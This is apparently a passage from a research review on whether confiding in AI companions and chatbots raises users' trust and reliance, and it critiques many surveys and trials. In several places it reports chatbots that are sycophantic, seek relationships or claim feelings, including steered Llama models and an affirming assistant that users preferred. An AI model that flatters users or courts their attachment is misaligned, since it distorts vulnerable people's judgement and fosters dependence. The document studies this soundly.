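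The largest survey of companion-app users measured disclosure but not trust. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to user-created characters. About half had used it for more than a year. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more willing to disclose to chatbots. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and the difference was larger among those who disclosed more.

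That last result depended on how the researchers identified companionship use. It appeared when they used the 11.8% of users who chose companionship as their main purpose, but was not significant when they used the 51% who described their relationship with chatbots in words such as "friend" or "partner". The result also doesn't show that confiding made anyone unhappy, because unhappy people may confide more.

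What people disclosed is more relevant to calibration. Zhang and colleagues also collected 4,664 chat sessions from 237 participants and used a language model to classify how much the messages disclosed. Conversations with high disclosure often concerned emotional distress (60.8%), suicidal thoughts (18.0%) or substance use (17.5%), while those with low disclosure were more often about topics such as philosophy or difficulties with learning. If these users come to trust a chatbot by confiding in it, they will be relying on it where a wrong answer could do serious harm, so each mistake may matter more even if the chatbot makes no more of them than before.

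Some of this disclosure may be fiction. Romantic role-play appeared in 68% of the donated sessions, and a user playing a character may describe that character's grief. One example of emotional support in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* is a user who seeks the strength to carry on a legacy during an ongoing conflict, which could easily be the plot of a fantasy story.

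Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tried to avoid this problem by removing 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play. They read the remaining 114 conversations with Replika and Character.AI, from 110 people, and labelled instances of 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance. One of these, "parasocial trust", means treating the chatbot's personalised advice or assessments as credible and trustworthy. It occurred 201 times, in 22 of the 114 conversations. A related behaviour, "emotional deference", means giving the chatbot authority over emotional judgements, such as whether the user is overthinking a problem. It occurred 87 times, in 13 conversations.

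Trust of this kind is not necessarily overtrust. Nguyen and colleagues point out that research on AI-assisted decisions has a fairly clear threshold for overreliance, which is accepting an output that is wrong or harmful. They found no equivalent for emotional support, so they define overreliance there by criteria such as whether the behaviour becomes compulsive or reduces the user's autonomy. A user who believes good advice can therefore receive the same "parasocial trust" label as one who believes bad advice. In one conversation, a man asked a character called Psychologist whether he should still try to contact a woman he liked. His question shows that he valued its opinion, but nobody knows the right answer.

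Parasocial trust coincided with harm 21 times, and in 11 of those cases the harm was dependency. The evidence for dependency was sometimes weak. In one example, a woman thanked the chatbot for a comforting conversation, which a friend would take as ordinary gratitude. Five of the 114 transcripts contained 61% of the turns that showed any of the 14 behaviours, so the totals mostly reflect a few people.

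Most of these transcripts also do not show trust growing over weeks. Only 63 participants had usable timestamps, and their median history covered a tenth of a day, or a few hours. The mean was 92 days because some histories were very long. The transcripts come from people Hwang and colleagues had surveyed, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The papers are also hard to reconcile, since Hwang and colleagues reported that 139 of the 167 people who shared their chats had records covering more than a month.

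Language models could help find parasocial trust in larger collections of chats. The best open model that Nguyen and colleagues tested had an F1 score of 0.91 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). But a larger share of its detections would be false alarms in the full collection, where about one in 63 of the users' messages showed parasocial trust, compared with one in five of the test messages.

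### Who shares their chats

People who share their private conversations with researchers differ from typical users. Zhang and colleagues offered an extra $20 for chat histories, and about one in five participants accepted. According to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, people who were more willing to disclose to chatbots were more likely to donate. Each additional unit on the disclosure measure multiplied the odds of donating by about 1.5, other things being equal, which would raise a 21% chance to about 28%. Single people and long-term users were also more likely to donate, while people with higher well-being were less likely to.

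A collection of donated chats will therefore contain too much disclosure and probably too much trust, at least in privacy, because people who fear leaks have a reason not to donate. Donors could also choose which conversations to share and remove sensitive parts, which would make the chats look less intimate than they were. This may partly offset the excess disclosure, but nobody can tell by how much from the donated chats alone.

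To correct for differences between donors and other users, Zhang and colleagues estimated each person's chance of donating from their age, gender, relationship status and length of use. They left out willingness to disclose, one of the clearest predictors of donation, so the correction depends on assumptions about the differences it doesn't include. The supplement's text also describes heavy users as more likely to donate, but its table shows they were less likely to.

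The same problem affects the month-long experiment with the plain chatbot. Hwang and colleagues invited only people who had shared chat records spanning several sessions. If those people were unusually willing to disclose, their growing openness with the new chatbot may not be typical of users who keep their conversations private.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional signs such as loneliness, openness about struggles and possible dependence in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. No one read the conversations, and OpenAI didn't need users to donate them. The researchers compared randomly chosen users of voice mode with the heaviest ones, who had been among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one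 day. Most conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

This concentration makes ordinary samples less informative. If one user in a hundred confides heavily, a survey of 168 people will include one or two of them. Deliberately sampling heavy users gives researchers more cases, but heavy users don't necessarily confide, since someone may talk to ChatGPT for hours a day to practise Spanish.

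Phang and colleagues also surveyed both groups in November 2024 and received 4,076 responses. The heaviest users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, although only a minority of either group did. They were also slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality, which suggests that some had come to rely on its consistency. The sample was again self-selected, because people chose whether to answer a pop-up survey. The survey also appeared only on the ChatGPT website, so it missed people who used only the phone app, where voice mode had at first been exclusively available.

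Users can describe how their trust grew, and the Replika interviews and My AI surveys are useful for that. Even with better sampling, though, they would not show whether the trust was warranted. A woman who says she trusts her companion more after three months can't show that its advice deserved it, and none of these researchers tested whether the advice was right. She also can't tell whether confiding in it caused the change, which is a question for randomised trials.

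## Randomised trials of personal conversation over several weeks

Random assignment can separate the effect of confiding from the traits that lead people to confide. If researchers randomly assign people to spend a month talking to a chatbot about either their marriage or an impersonal subject, both groups should contain similar numbers of lonely, anxious and trusting people. A difference in trust at the end would then probably come from the conversations. But researchers can assign only a subject or a type of chatbot, and someone in the personal group may still spend the month talking about impersonal things.

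### Personal and political conversation

For the largest of these trials, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults in 2025. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 1,820 stayed until the final week, and dropout did not differ between the groups. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta that is much weaker than today's leading assistants.

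Kirk and colleagues randomised the topic, the chatbot's memory and how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. Half of the participants discussed their emotional and personal lives, choosing topics from a menu that covered areas such as health, careers and relationships. The other half debated UK policies with the chatbot, which argued for the policies. For half of all participants, the chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, while for the rest it started afresh every day.

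The researchers used a steering vector to control relationship-seeking. A language model converts text into lists of numbers called activations, which pass through layers before the model produces its next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model towards a particular behaviour. If the activations are *a* and the vector is *v*, the later layers receive *a* + λ*v*, where the multiplier λ sets the strength and direction of the push.

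Each participant talked to a chatbot set to one of five values of λ. At +1, the warmest setting, it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own, and showed an interest in the relationship. At 0 it behaved as Llama normally does, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

Kirk and colleagues trained the vector on 15,896 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. The training adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. In a preliminary experiment, 297 people rated conversations at different settings of λ. As λ rose, they found the chatbot steadily more relationship-seeking and about equally coherent.

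Users can undo a written instruction to be friendly, although it would have been simpler to use. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked a chatbot to change its manner, for example to act more like a tool. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. If the steered model had shifted as easily, participants who wanted warmth could have asked for it, and the warmth they received would have depended on their own preferences as well as on random assignment.

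Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with several statements from 0 to 100. The reliance score combined two of these: that they wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions, and that they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. Another statement was about how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts with the AI. They rated its helpfulness after every conversation. The table shows the average differences over the month, in points.

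| Rating | Emotional compared with political topics | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | +8.6 | +2.7 |
| Comfort with disclosing | +6.7 | +2.5 |
| Feeling understood | +3.5 | +10.3 |
| Helpfulness | −4.3 | +0.2 (not significant) |

The gap in reliance between topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and the gap in comfort with disclosing grew from 4.2 to 9.3. The rated helpfulness of emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to political ones, or a little over five points between the first session and the twentieth.

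Compared with people who debated policy, those who talked about their own lives reported relying on the chatbot more as the weeks passed, but found each conversation less helpful. This comes close to showing that their trust in the chatbot grew beyond its value to them. Kirk and colleagues relate the month's results to a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting things that they like less and less.

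However, a helpfulness rating is the user's opinion, and nobody checked whether the chatbot's advice was right. If it gave excellent advice about sleep that users underrated, their growing reliance would have made them better calibrated. The reliance and helpfulness scores also measure different things, so the difference between them isn't a calibration gap, and only their directions of change can be compared.

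The reliance score also has problems. Half of it measures a wish for more conversation, which a user can have without believing any of the advice. The other half is self-reported behaviour, and someone who "used" the chatbot's information may have checked it first. Participants also have more opportunity to act on personal advice, such as a suggestion about a difficult manager, than on an argument for a change in national policy. That difference in opportunity alone could account for the 7.2-point gap in the first week.

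It is a weaker explanation for the gap's later growth of 2.9 points, because the opportunity existed from the start. The gap may also have grown because reliance fell in the political group, since debating policy with a machine every weekday for a month could plausibly make people rely on it less. If reliance had stayed at 47 in the emotional group and fallen from 40 to 37 in the political group, the gap would have grown by three points without reliance rising in either group.

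Topic is also an imperfect measure of how deeply participants disclosed. A participant could choose careers from the menu and talk only about the format of her CV, while someone debating health policy might mention his own illness. The disclosure rating measures how comfortable people feel telling the chatbot things, but they may feel comfortable and still tell it very little. The chatbot also argued for one side in the political debates, which may have made those participants warier of it, so some of the difference between the groups could come from distrust of an advocate rather than from confiding.

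The trial provides better evidence on whether people come to believe a chatbot because they feel it understands them. The relationship-seeking chatbots increased the feeling of being understood about three times as much as emotional topics did, but increased reliance only about a third as much. If feeling understood were the main reason people relied on a chatbot, the relationship-seeking chatbots should have increased reliance more than emotional topics did. The feeling of being understood also declined by 1.7 points per week across all conditions, so it is unlikely to explain a growing gap in reliance, although it may have declined less among people who discussed personal matters.

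Warmth could still have worsened calibration by making the chatbot less reliable. On tests of sycophancy, the tendency to affirm users' views whether or not they are right, Llama's score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Most of its other abilities changed little within the narrower range that participants used, from −1 to 1. People therefore relied slightly more on the chatbots that were more likely to agree with them. The sycophancy scores come from standard test questions, though, and the chatbot may have behaved differently in participants' conversations.

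Attachment to the chatbot, including reliance, peaked at λ = 0.5 rather than at the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at λ = 0.28. So ordinary commercial assistants were already closer to the setting that produced the most attachment than to the cold, formal end of the scale.

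Participants noticed when the chatbot had memory, rating how well it remembered them at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without, but surprisingly, memory mostly made no difference to their other ratings. Even without memory, relationship-seeking chatbots scored 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember the user, so a chatbot does not need memory to give people some sense of being known.

Repeated conversation seems to have more effect than a single session. After the month, people who had discussed emotional topics were more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, by 7.5 points. In a companion study of 1,506 people who had only one session, the difference a month later was 2.7 points and not significant. However, Kirk and colleagues did not randomise people between the two studies, and intending to seek an AI's company is different from believing its advice. They also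 ran weekly persuasion tasks, including one about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity, but kept those results for a separate paper.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial and its revision

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a trial of similar length (28 days) in which the assigned conversations made no detectable difference. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The nine groups combined three types of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended) with three modes (text, a neutral voice and an expressive voice). The researchers asked participants to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and gave them prompts for their type of conversation.

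The trial's reported results differ between versions of the paper. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) reported that some of the assigned conditions affected the outcomes. The abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the conditions on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. Anyone who cites the March draft as evidence that personal conversation had such effects is relying on results the researchers have since replaced.

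Fang and colleagues found that both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across the conditions, so the null result can't be explained by the groups all having had the same conversations. If the researchers divided people evenly, each type of conversation had about 327 participants. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations between two types, before any correction for multiple tests. Judging by its confidence interval, the effect of topic on reliance in Kirk and colleagues' trial was about 0.3 standard deviations. Fang and colleagues' trial would probably have detected an effect of that size on emotional dependence, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

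How much people chose to use the chatbot predicted their outcomes better than their assigned group did. Those who used it more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their group. Because the extra use was voluntary, it could have made people more dependent, or people who were already dependent could have used the chatbot more.

The trial's findings on trust are ambiguous in the same way. People who trusted the chatbot more, and were more attracted to it socially, also had higher emotional dependence and more problematic use. But the researchers measured trust only at the end of the month, so there is no way to tell whether anyone's trust rose. Trusting people may have become dependent, dependent people may have come to trust the chatbot, or a month of pleasant conversations may have increased both. Emotional dependence also doesn't show that a user's trust is poorly calibrated, because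 a dependent user may still judge accurately how often the chatbot is wrong.

A later paper, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), describes a month-long trial with the same number of participants and the same nine conditions, along with shorter experiments in which people exchanged about a dozen messages with an AI or a human stranger. It concludes that emotional support from AI shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose to receive it. The shorter experiments asked participants whether they would rather discuss a significant emotional experience with an AI companion or a human stranger in future. Preferring AI as a listener resembles the wish for more conversation in the UK trial's reliance score. Both can grow without any change in how accurate people think the AI is.

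### Chatbots that disclose in return

A chatbot can try to elicit deep disclosure by talking about itself. In *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change*, Lee (2021) tested this with 47 students at a university in Japan. Each student used one of three versions of a chatbot for three weeks. All three versions prompted students to keep a daily journal and, every other day, asked two sensitive questions about subjects such as family problems, money or sexual relationships. Two versions also made small talk, in which one revealed a little about its supposed thoughts and feelings and the other revealed a lot. Each group had 15 or 16 students, with a similar balance of gender and psychological distress across groups.

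Students disclosed more about their feelings in answer to the sensitive questions when the chatbot talked about itself, and the difference between groups grew after about the eleventh day. Students with the most self-revealing chatbot wrote the longest answers, but they did not disclose significantly more feelings than students whose chatbot revealed a little. In the journal, students in all groups wrote less about their feelings as the weeks passed. Over the same period, people can therefore disclose more in response to some of a chatbot's questions and less in response to others. This may partly explain why earlier studies that followed users without randomising them disagreed.

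Trust followed a different pattern from disclosure. After the first week, average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.8 among students whose chatbot revealed nothing about itself, 5.6 where it revealed a little and 6.0 where it revealed a lot. Two weeks later the averages were 5.3, 6.0 and 6.3. Students trusted both self-revealing chatbots significantly more than the one that revealed nothing, but trust did not rise significantly over time in any group.

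The groups already differed in trust after a week, when they were still disclosing to a similar depth. As their disclosures moved apart, the gap between the highest and lowest trust scores shrank slightly, from 1.2 points to 1.0. This fits poorly with the theory that confiding builds trust, which predicts that the gap should have widened. It fits better with the idea that people quickly form an impression of a friendly chatbot and keep it. The evidence is weak, however, because the groups were small, the most trusting one had little room left to rise on the scale, and Lee did not measure trust before the students began.

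The comparison is harder to interpret because the chatbot that revealed nothing also made no small talk. The other groups therefore had more conversation as well as more disclosure from the chatbot, and familiarity alone could have raised their trust. Lee also told every student that the chatbot drew on a human counsellor's background and experience, which gave them a reason to trust it regardless of what they told it.

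In interviews, many students said they could answer sensitive questions freely because they did not have to worry about a chatbot's reaction. One felt able to answer a question about a sexual relationship only because no human was asking. If students disclosed deeply because they had little to lose, they could come to disclose more without trusting the chatbot more.

People assigned a personal task may also reveal little about themselves. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) followed 26 university students who did daily therapy exercises for two weeks with either a text chatbot or a small talking robot. Both used GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete. The share of replies that revealed intimate opinions, judgements or emotions fell from 20% on the first day to 12% on the last among the 12 chatbot users, but rose from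 27% to 42% among the 14 robot users.

The robot's physical presence may have kept students interested, or the exercises may have suited speech better than text. With so few people, one or two talkative students could also have changed the averages substantially. The exercises were personal by design, but the chatbot users still became less intimate. A trial that assigns personal conversation for a month may in practice compare a group that confides less and less with a group that never confided.

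### Companion and friendlike conversation

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika about any subject they chose or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Of these, 155 completed the study. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought their daily task had affected their relationships.

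This trial is a poor test of confiding, because the researchers asked people in the chatbot group not to share sensitive or identifiable information, for security reasons. Trust was also not one of the main outcomes. The trial does provide evidence about who comes to see a chatbot as human-like. People who said on the first day that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to tended to attribute more human qualities to Replika later (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness on the first day had almost no correlation with this (0.03). If a personality trait or need explains why some users both confide in a chatbot and trust it, a desire for connection may be a better candidate than loneliness.

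People who saw Replika as more human-like also reported that it had affected their relationships more, with a correlation of 0.52. The word-game players showed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.33. Some of the association may therefore come from people who give high ratings to everything, rather than from a chatbot being more influential when people see a mind in it. Guingrich and Graziano found a stronger correlation for Replika, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, but the same problem could affect studies in which the same users rate both a chatbot's human qualities and their trust in it.

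A smaller experiment measured trust directly. Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, asked 52 people recruited at a university in Singapore to spend five evenings talking to ChatGPT as a friend and five evenings writing a journal, for at least five minutes at a time. The order of the two tasks was random, with a two-day break between them. Participants chose their own subjects and all gave ChatGPT the same prompt to make it friendly. Journaling is a good comparison because people can reflect on their day in both tasks but get replies only from ChatGPT.

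Trust was 3.30 out of 5 after the conversations and 3.25 after journaling. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.11 to 0.21 points, so a large effect is unlikely. The trust scale concerned AI in general and included a statement about being able to "count on it to be correct all the time", which makes it closer to a measure of perceived reliability than most scales in this field. Participants' ratings of AI's intelligence were 3.70 after each task, and their dependence on generative AI did not differ significantly.

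Participants rated AI's empathy at 67.8 out of 100 after talking to ChatGPT and 51.6 after journaling, but trust did not detectably differ between the two conditions. This suggests that people can feel understood by a chatbot without concluding that it is more likely to be right.

The design could have hidden a lasting change in trust, though. Twenty-seven of the participants talked to ChatGPT first, so they had already used it for a week when they answered the questions about journaling. If those conversations had raised their trust and it had stayed high, the comparison would have missed the increase. Ho and colleagues did not measure trust before the experiment, so they could compare the two tasks but not show whether either changed anyone's trust. Five evenings of small talk may also be too little for trust to develop, and many participants may not have confided anything.

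### Whether personal talk raises reliance

The trials give different answers partly because they compared personal or friendly conversation with different activities and measured different things.

| Trial | Comparison | Closest measure to reliance or trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Debating UK policy with a chatbot | Self-reported reliance | Higher, and the gap grew |
| Fang and colleagues | Non-personal or open-ended conversation | Emotional dependence | No significant difference |
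| Lee | A chatbot that revealed nothing about itself | Trust | Higher, but no significant growth |
| Ho and colleagues | Writing a journal | Trust in AI | No significant difference |

The two largest trials conflict less than they appear to. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot, and a user can act on its advice without needing it in that way. The UK trial's closest measure of emotional dependence was how sad participants felt when the week's conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues list reliance, comfort with disclosing and feeling understood among the things that emotional topics increased, but they do not list this sadness. Both trials are therefore consistent with the idea that personal conversation makes people use a chatbot's advice more without making them much more attached to it.

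The UK result could also arise because the comparison group debated policy. Almost any conversation about a user's own life produces more usable suggestions than an argument about government policy. If the comparison group had spent the month discussing recipes or home repairs, they might have reported acting on the chatbot's advice just as often.

The trials' results are more consistent on perceived ability. Warm or friendly conversation makes a chatbot seem more understanding but has little effect on how competent people think it is. The relationship-seeking chatbots in the UK trial scored 10.3 points higher for understanding but only 0.2 higher for helpfulness, and friendliness made ChatGPT seem more empathetic but not more intelligent. Lee's students are a partial exception because they trusted the self-revealing chatbots more. However, their ratings don't show whether they thought those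 chatbots knew more.

These results count against the simplest version of the theory that users who find a chatbot warm will also think it more competent. They don't rule out overtrust, because the UK participants reported relying slightly more on the warmer chatbots while rating them no more helpful. A user may start to take more of a chatbot's advice without thinking it any more capable, and a questionnaire about its competence would not detect that change.

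## Whether people act on the assistant's personal advice

A chatbot's wrong answer about medication harms a user only if she acts on it. In three large trials, participants reported what they had done, or intended to do, with a chatbot's advice about their own lives. Participants in the first trial had a single conversation with the chatbot, those in the second talked to it daily for five days, and those in the third talked to it several times a week for three weeks.

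### Following advice after one conversation

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 UK adults for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. They randomly assigned most participants to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest to discuss a hobby. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice. Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby.

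After talking to a chatbot for 20 minutes, 76% of people said they had acted on its personal advice, without a month of confiding in it first. This high starting figure limits what a yes-or-no question could reveal about longer use, because it can rise by only 24 points.

The gap between the two groups may reflect how much personal advice people received rather than how much they trusted each piece. GPT-4o gave about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange even in conversations about hobbies, and it gave more when people discussed problems, so those people had more chances to follow at least one suggestion. If a user has a 20% chance of following any single suggestion, she has a 59% chance of following at least one out of four and a 74% chance with six. That difference is about as large as the gap in the trial.

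The researchers also varied the chatbot's instructions, but telling it to emphasize safety more or to give more concrete advice made no reliable difference to whether people followed its advice. Giving it the participant's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to eight percentage points.

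That extra reliance may have been justified, since a user can be right to rely more on an adviser who knows her circumstances. The chatbot did not give more advice when it had personal information, but its advice may have suited users better. People who followed personalised advice were slightly more likely to say it had made them feel better, and the personalised group had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up.

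After two to three weeks, people who discussed a problem with the assistant had no measurably higher well-being than people who discussed a hobby, even though they followed the advice more often. Well-being is an imprecise measure of how good advice is, since a good suggestion about a CV might not make anyone happier within three weeks. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high rate of following advice as a sign that the advice was good.

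### Whether reliance should fall as stakes rise

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users "did not calibrate their reliance on this advice to the stakes involved". A language model rated the most important advice in each conversation for how consequential it was, how hard to reverse and how long it would take to carry out, and the researchers combined these ratings into a single stakes score. The score did not reliably predict whether people followed the advice they received, and they reported following more than 60% of the high-stakes advice.

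Following advice about leaving a job as often as advice about going to bed earlier is a calibration error only if the higher-stakes advice was less reliable, and the trial's safety check showed no sign that it was. A separate model screened every message before participants saw it and replaced any it flagged as harmful. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages and judged 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. The rate did not vary significantly with the stakes.

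Users still have good reasons to be more careful when more is at stake. Suppose advice is right with probability *p*, and a user who follows it gains *G* if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong. Following it is worthwhile on average when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*. If the advice is right 95% of the time and she stands to gain or lose 10, she gains 9 on average by following it. If she stands to gain or lose 1,000, she gains 900 on average, so she should still follow it. But if following the advice about her tablets only saves her a phone call worth 10, while a mistake would lose her 10,000, she loses about 490 on average and should ring the pharmacist. She trusts the advice equally in all three cases. Her decision changes because of how much she could lose compared with what she could gain, which the stakes score did not measure.

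High stakes also make checking more worthwhile. Someone who checked with a pharmacist before taking the tablets would truthfully report following the chatbot's advice. People could therefore have checked the riskier advice much more carefully and still reported following it just as often.

The harm figures don't prove that the users were well calibrated, either, because 22 people are too few to rule out a substantial difference. If 15 of them had been in the higher-stakes half of the sample and seven in the other half, the rate would have been about twice as high in the higher-stakes half, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

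Harm was also hard to judge. The researchers trained the screening model on examples graded by professionals, who often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.35 for medical advice and only 0.11 for mental health. The model classified 96% of test examples correctly, but the researchers had removed the examples that caused the most disagreement and those with a moderate level of harm. Advice can also be wrong without breaking any safety rule, as may happen when a chatbot encourages someone to stay in a job she ought to leave.

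A more cautious version of the researchers' concern is persuasive, because participants did not know how often the chatbot gave harmful advice and might have followed a less reliable chatbot just as readily. Users who don't become more careful as the stakes rise depend on the developer to keep the advice safe. But there are hints that participants held back a little. Those who described their problem as very severe followed the advice least often, at 62%, although severe problems may be harder to act on within three weeks. The estimated effect of stakes was also slightly negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Very few people received advice with very high stakes, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions such as stopping a medicine.

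Experiments in which researchers set the stakes avoid some of these problems, but their results are mixed. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants deliberated longer when the stakes were higher, yet they tended to defer more to incorrect AI recommendations. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice made people more confident in their answers, and higher stakes reduced this increase by nearly a quarter. The stakes did not detectably change how the advice affected people's accuracy or their willingness to withhold judgement. Neither result suggests that high stakes are enough to make people reliably spot bad advice.

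### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether people become more willing to act on a chatbot's advice as they return to it. They analysed data from 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot kept no information between sessions, another's received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

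After each session, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they would act on that day's advice. In the group whose chatbot kept no information, agreement rose by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale between the first session and the fifth. Closeness rose by about 0.6 points, also on a seven-point scale, and ratings of how intimate or deep the conversations were rose by about 0.4. Participants also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful. Their ratings of how appropriately it behaved stayed flat, so they were not simply giving higher scores to everything.

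Personalisation made little difference to these trends. Closeness, perceived competence and reported intimacy rose at similar rates in all three groups. Willingness to act on the advice rose slightly faster among people whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile, but it had started lower in that group.

This pattern would be expected if confiding led people to rely on the chatbot, but the change in topics could also have raised both disclosure and willingness to act on advice, even if nobody's trust rose. On the first day, participants drew up a "blueprint" for a healthy relationship. Later topics included personal boundaries and a time when someone had hurt them, and on the fifth day they planned a difficult conversation they needed to have. Advice about a planned conversation is easier to act on than a list of ideals, and the later topics also invited more intimate answers.

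Comparing the groups avoids this problem, because they all discussed the same topics. The researchers used a language model to count the pieces of personal information in participants' messages. The count rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but participants' willingness to act on its advice did not rise faster, as it should have if disclosure strongly increased reliance. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference in disclosure was small, at about 0.4 pieces of information by the fifth session.

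On the first day, both groups with personalised chatbots were also less willing to act on the advice than the other group, by 0.34 and 0.39 points. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. This can't explain the result for the chatbot with memory, which had nothing to remember yet. They also note that the personalised chatbots had different written instructions. That difference may be the better explanation, and it might also help to explain why Luettgau and colleagues found that personal information had the opposite effect.

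### The impossible suggestions

A user's willingness to act on advice doesn't show that she would accept bad advice, so after the fifth session Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a task that included wrong suggestions. They asked for up to 20 physically possible uses for a paperclip and paid $0.10 for each valid use, plus $2 if every use was valid. Participants could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant and copy as many as they liked. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router or hanging holiday ornaments. The researchers classed the other ten as impossible, including slicing loaves of bread and extending a wifi signal. They measured overreliance as the number of impossible suggestions each person submitted.

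The two groups with personalised chatbots submitted an average of 0.12 and 0.17 more impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation, but neither difference was significant. Given the uncertainty in these figures, an average difference of even one whole suggestion is unlikely. People whose chatbot had memory submitted about half a plausible suggestion more on average, but the researchers did not correct this result for the number of comparisons they made.

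The null result concerns only personalisation. It does not show that five days of confiding left overtrust unchanged, because every group did the task only once, after the five days of conversation. If participants in all three groups would have accepted two impossible suggestions on the first day and four on the last, the comparison between groups would still have found no difference.

The task is also an imperfect measure of trust. Some of the "impossible" uses are possible. A magnetised steel paperclip can replace a compass needle, and people do pick locks with paperclips, so a participant who accepted these suggestions could have been right. The bonus could also lead two people who trusted the assistant equally to submit very different lists. Someone whose list is otherwise valid should add a doubtful use only if she is at least 95% sure of it, because she stands to gain $0.10 and lose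 $2. But once she suspects that one of her entries is wrong, she loses nothing by adding more doubtful ones.

The paperclip task also has little to do with relationships. After five days of personal conversation, a user might overtrust the chatbot's opinion of her husband but not what it says about paperclips. The task could detect trust that had spread to unrelated subjects, but it would miss overtrust limited to the subject she had confided about.

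### Three weeks with an assistant that agrees

The longest of the three trials varied how much the assistant agreed with people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Three groups were each assigned 12 sessions to discuss personal dilemmas with a version of the assistant. One version affirmed their views, a neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging version questioned their reasoning. A fourth group had no assigned conversations.

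Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between these ratings was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. By the end of the study, people were nearly as inclined to turn to the sycophantic assistant as to close friends and family. The difference between the assistants appeared early and lasted through the three weeks.

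To find out why, the researchers estimated how much of the difference other ratings could account for. Feeling understood accounted for 59% of it, finding the conversations helpful for 48% and positive mood for 34%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the explanations overlap. Greater certainty did not account for the difference. The analysis cannot prove that feeling understood caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign that feeling at random. Rating the conversations as helpful could also partly mean that the advice was good.

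Shorter experiments in the same project support the idea that people valued being understood more than the advice. After a single conversation, 391 people rated the sycophantic assistant higher than the neutral one for emotional support and validation, but not significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. People may therefore take their problems to an assistant without believing that its advice is any better.

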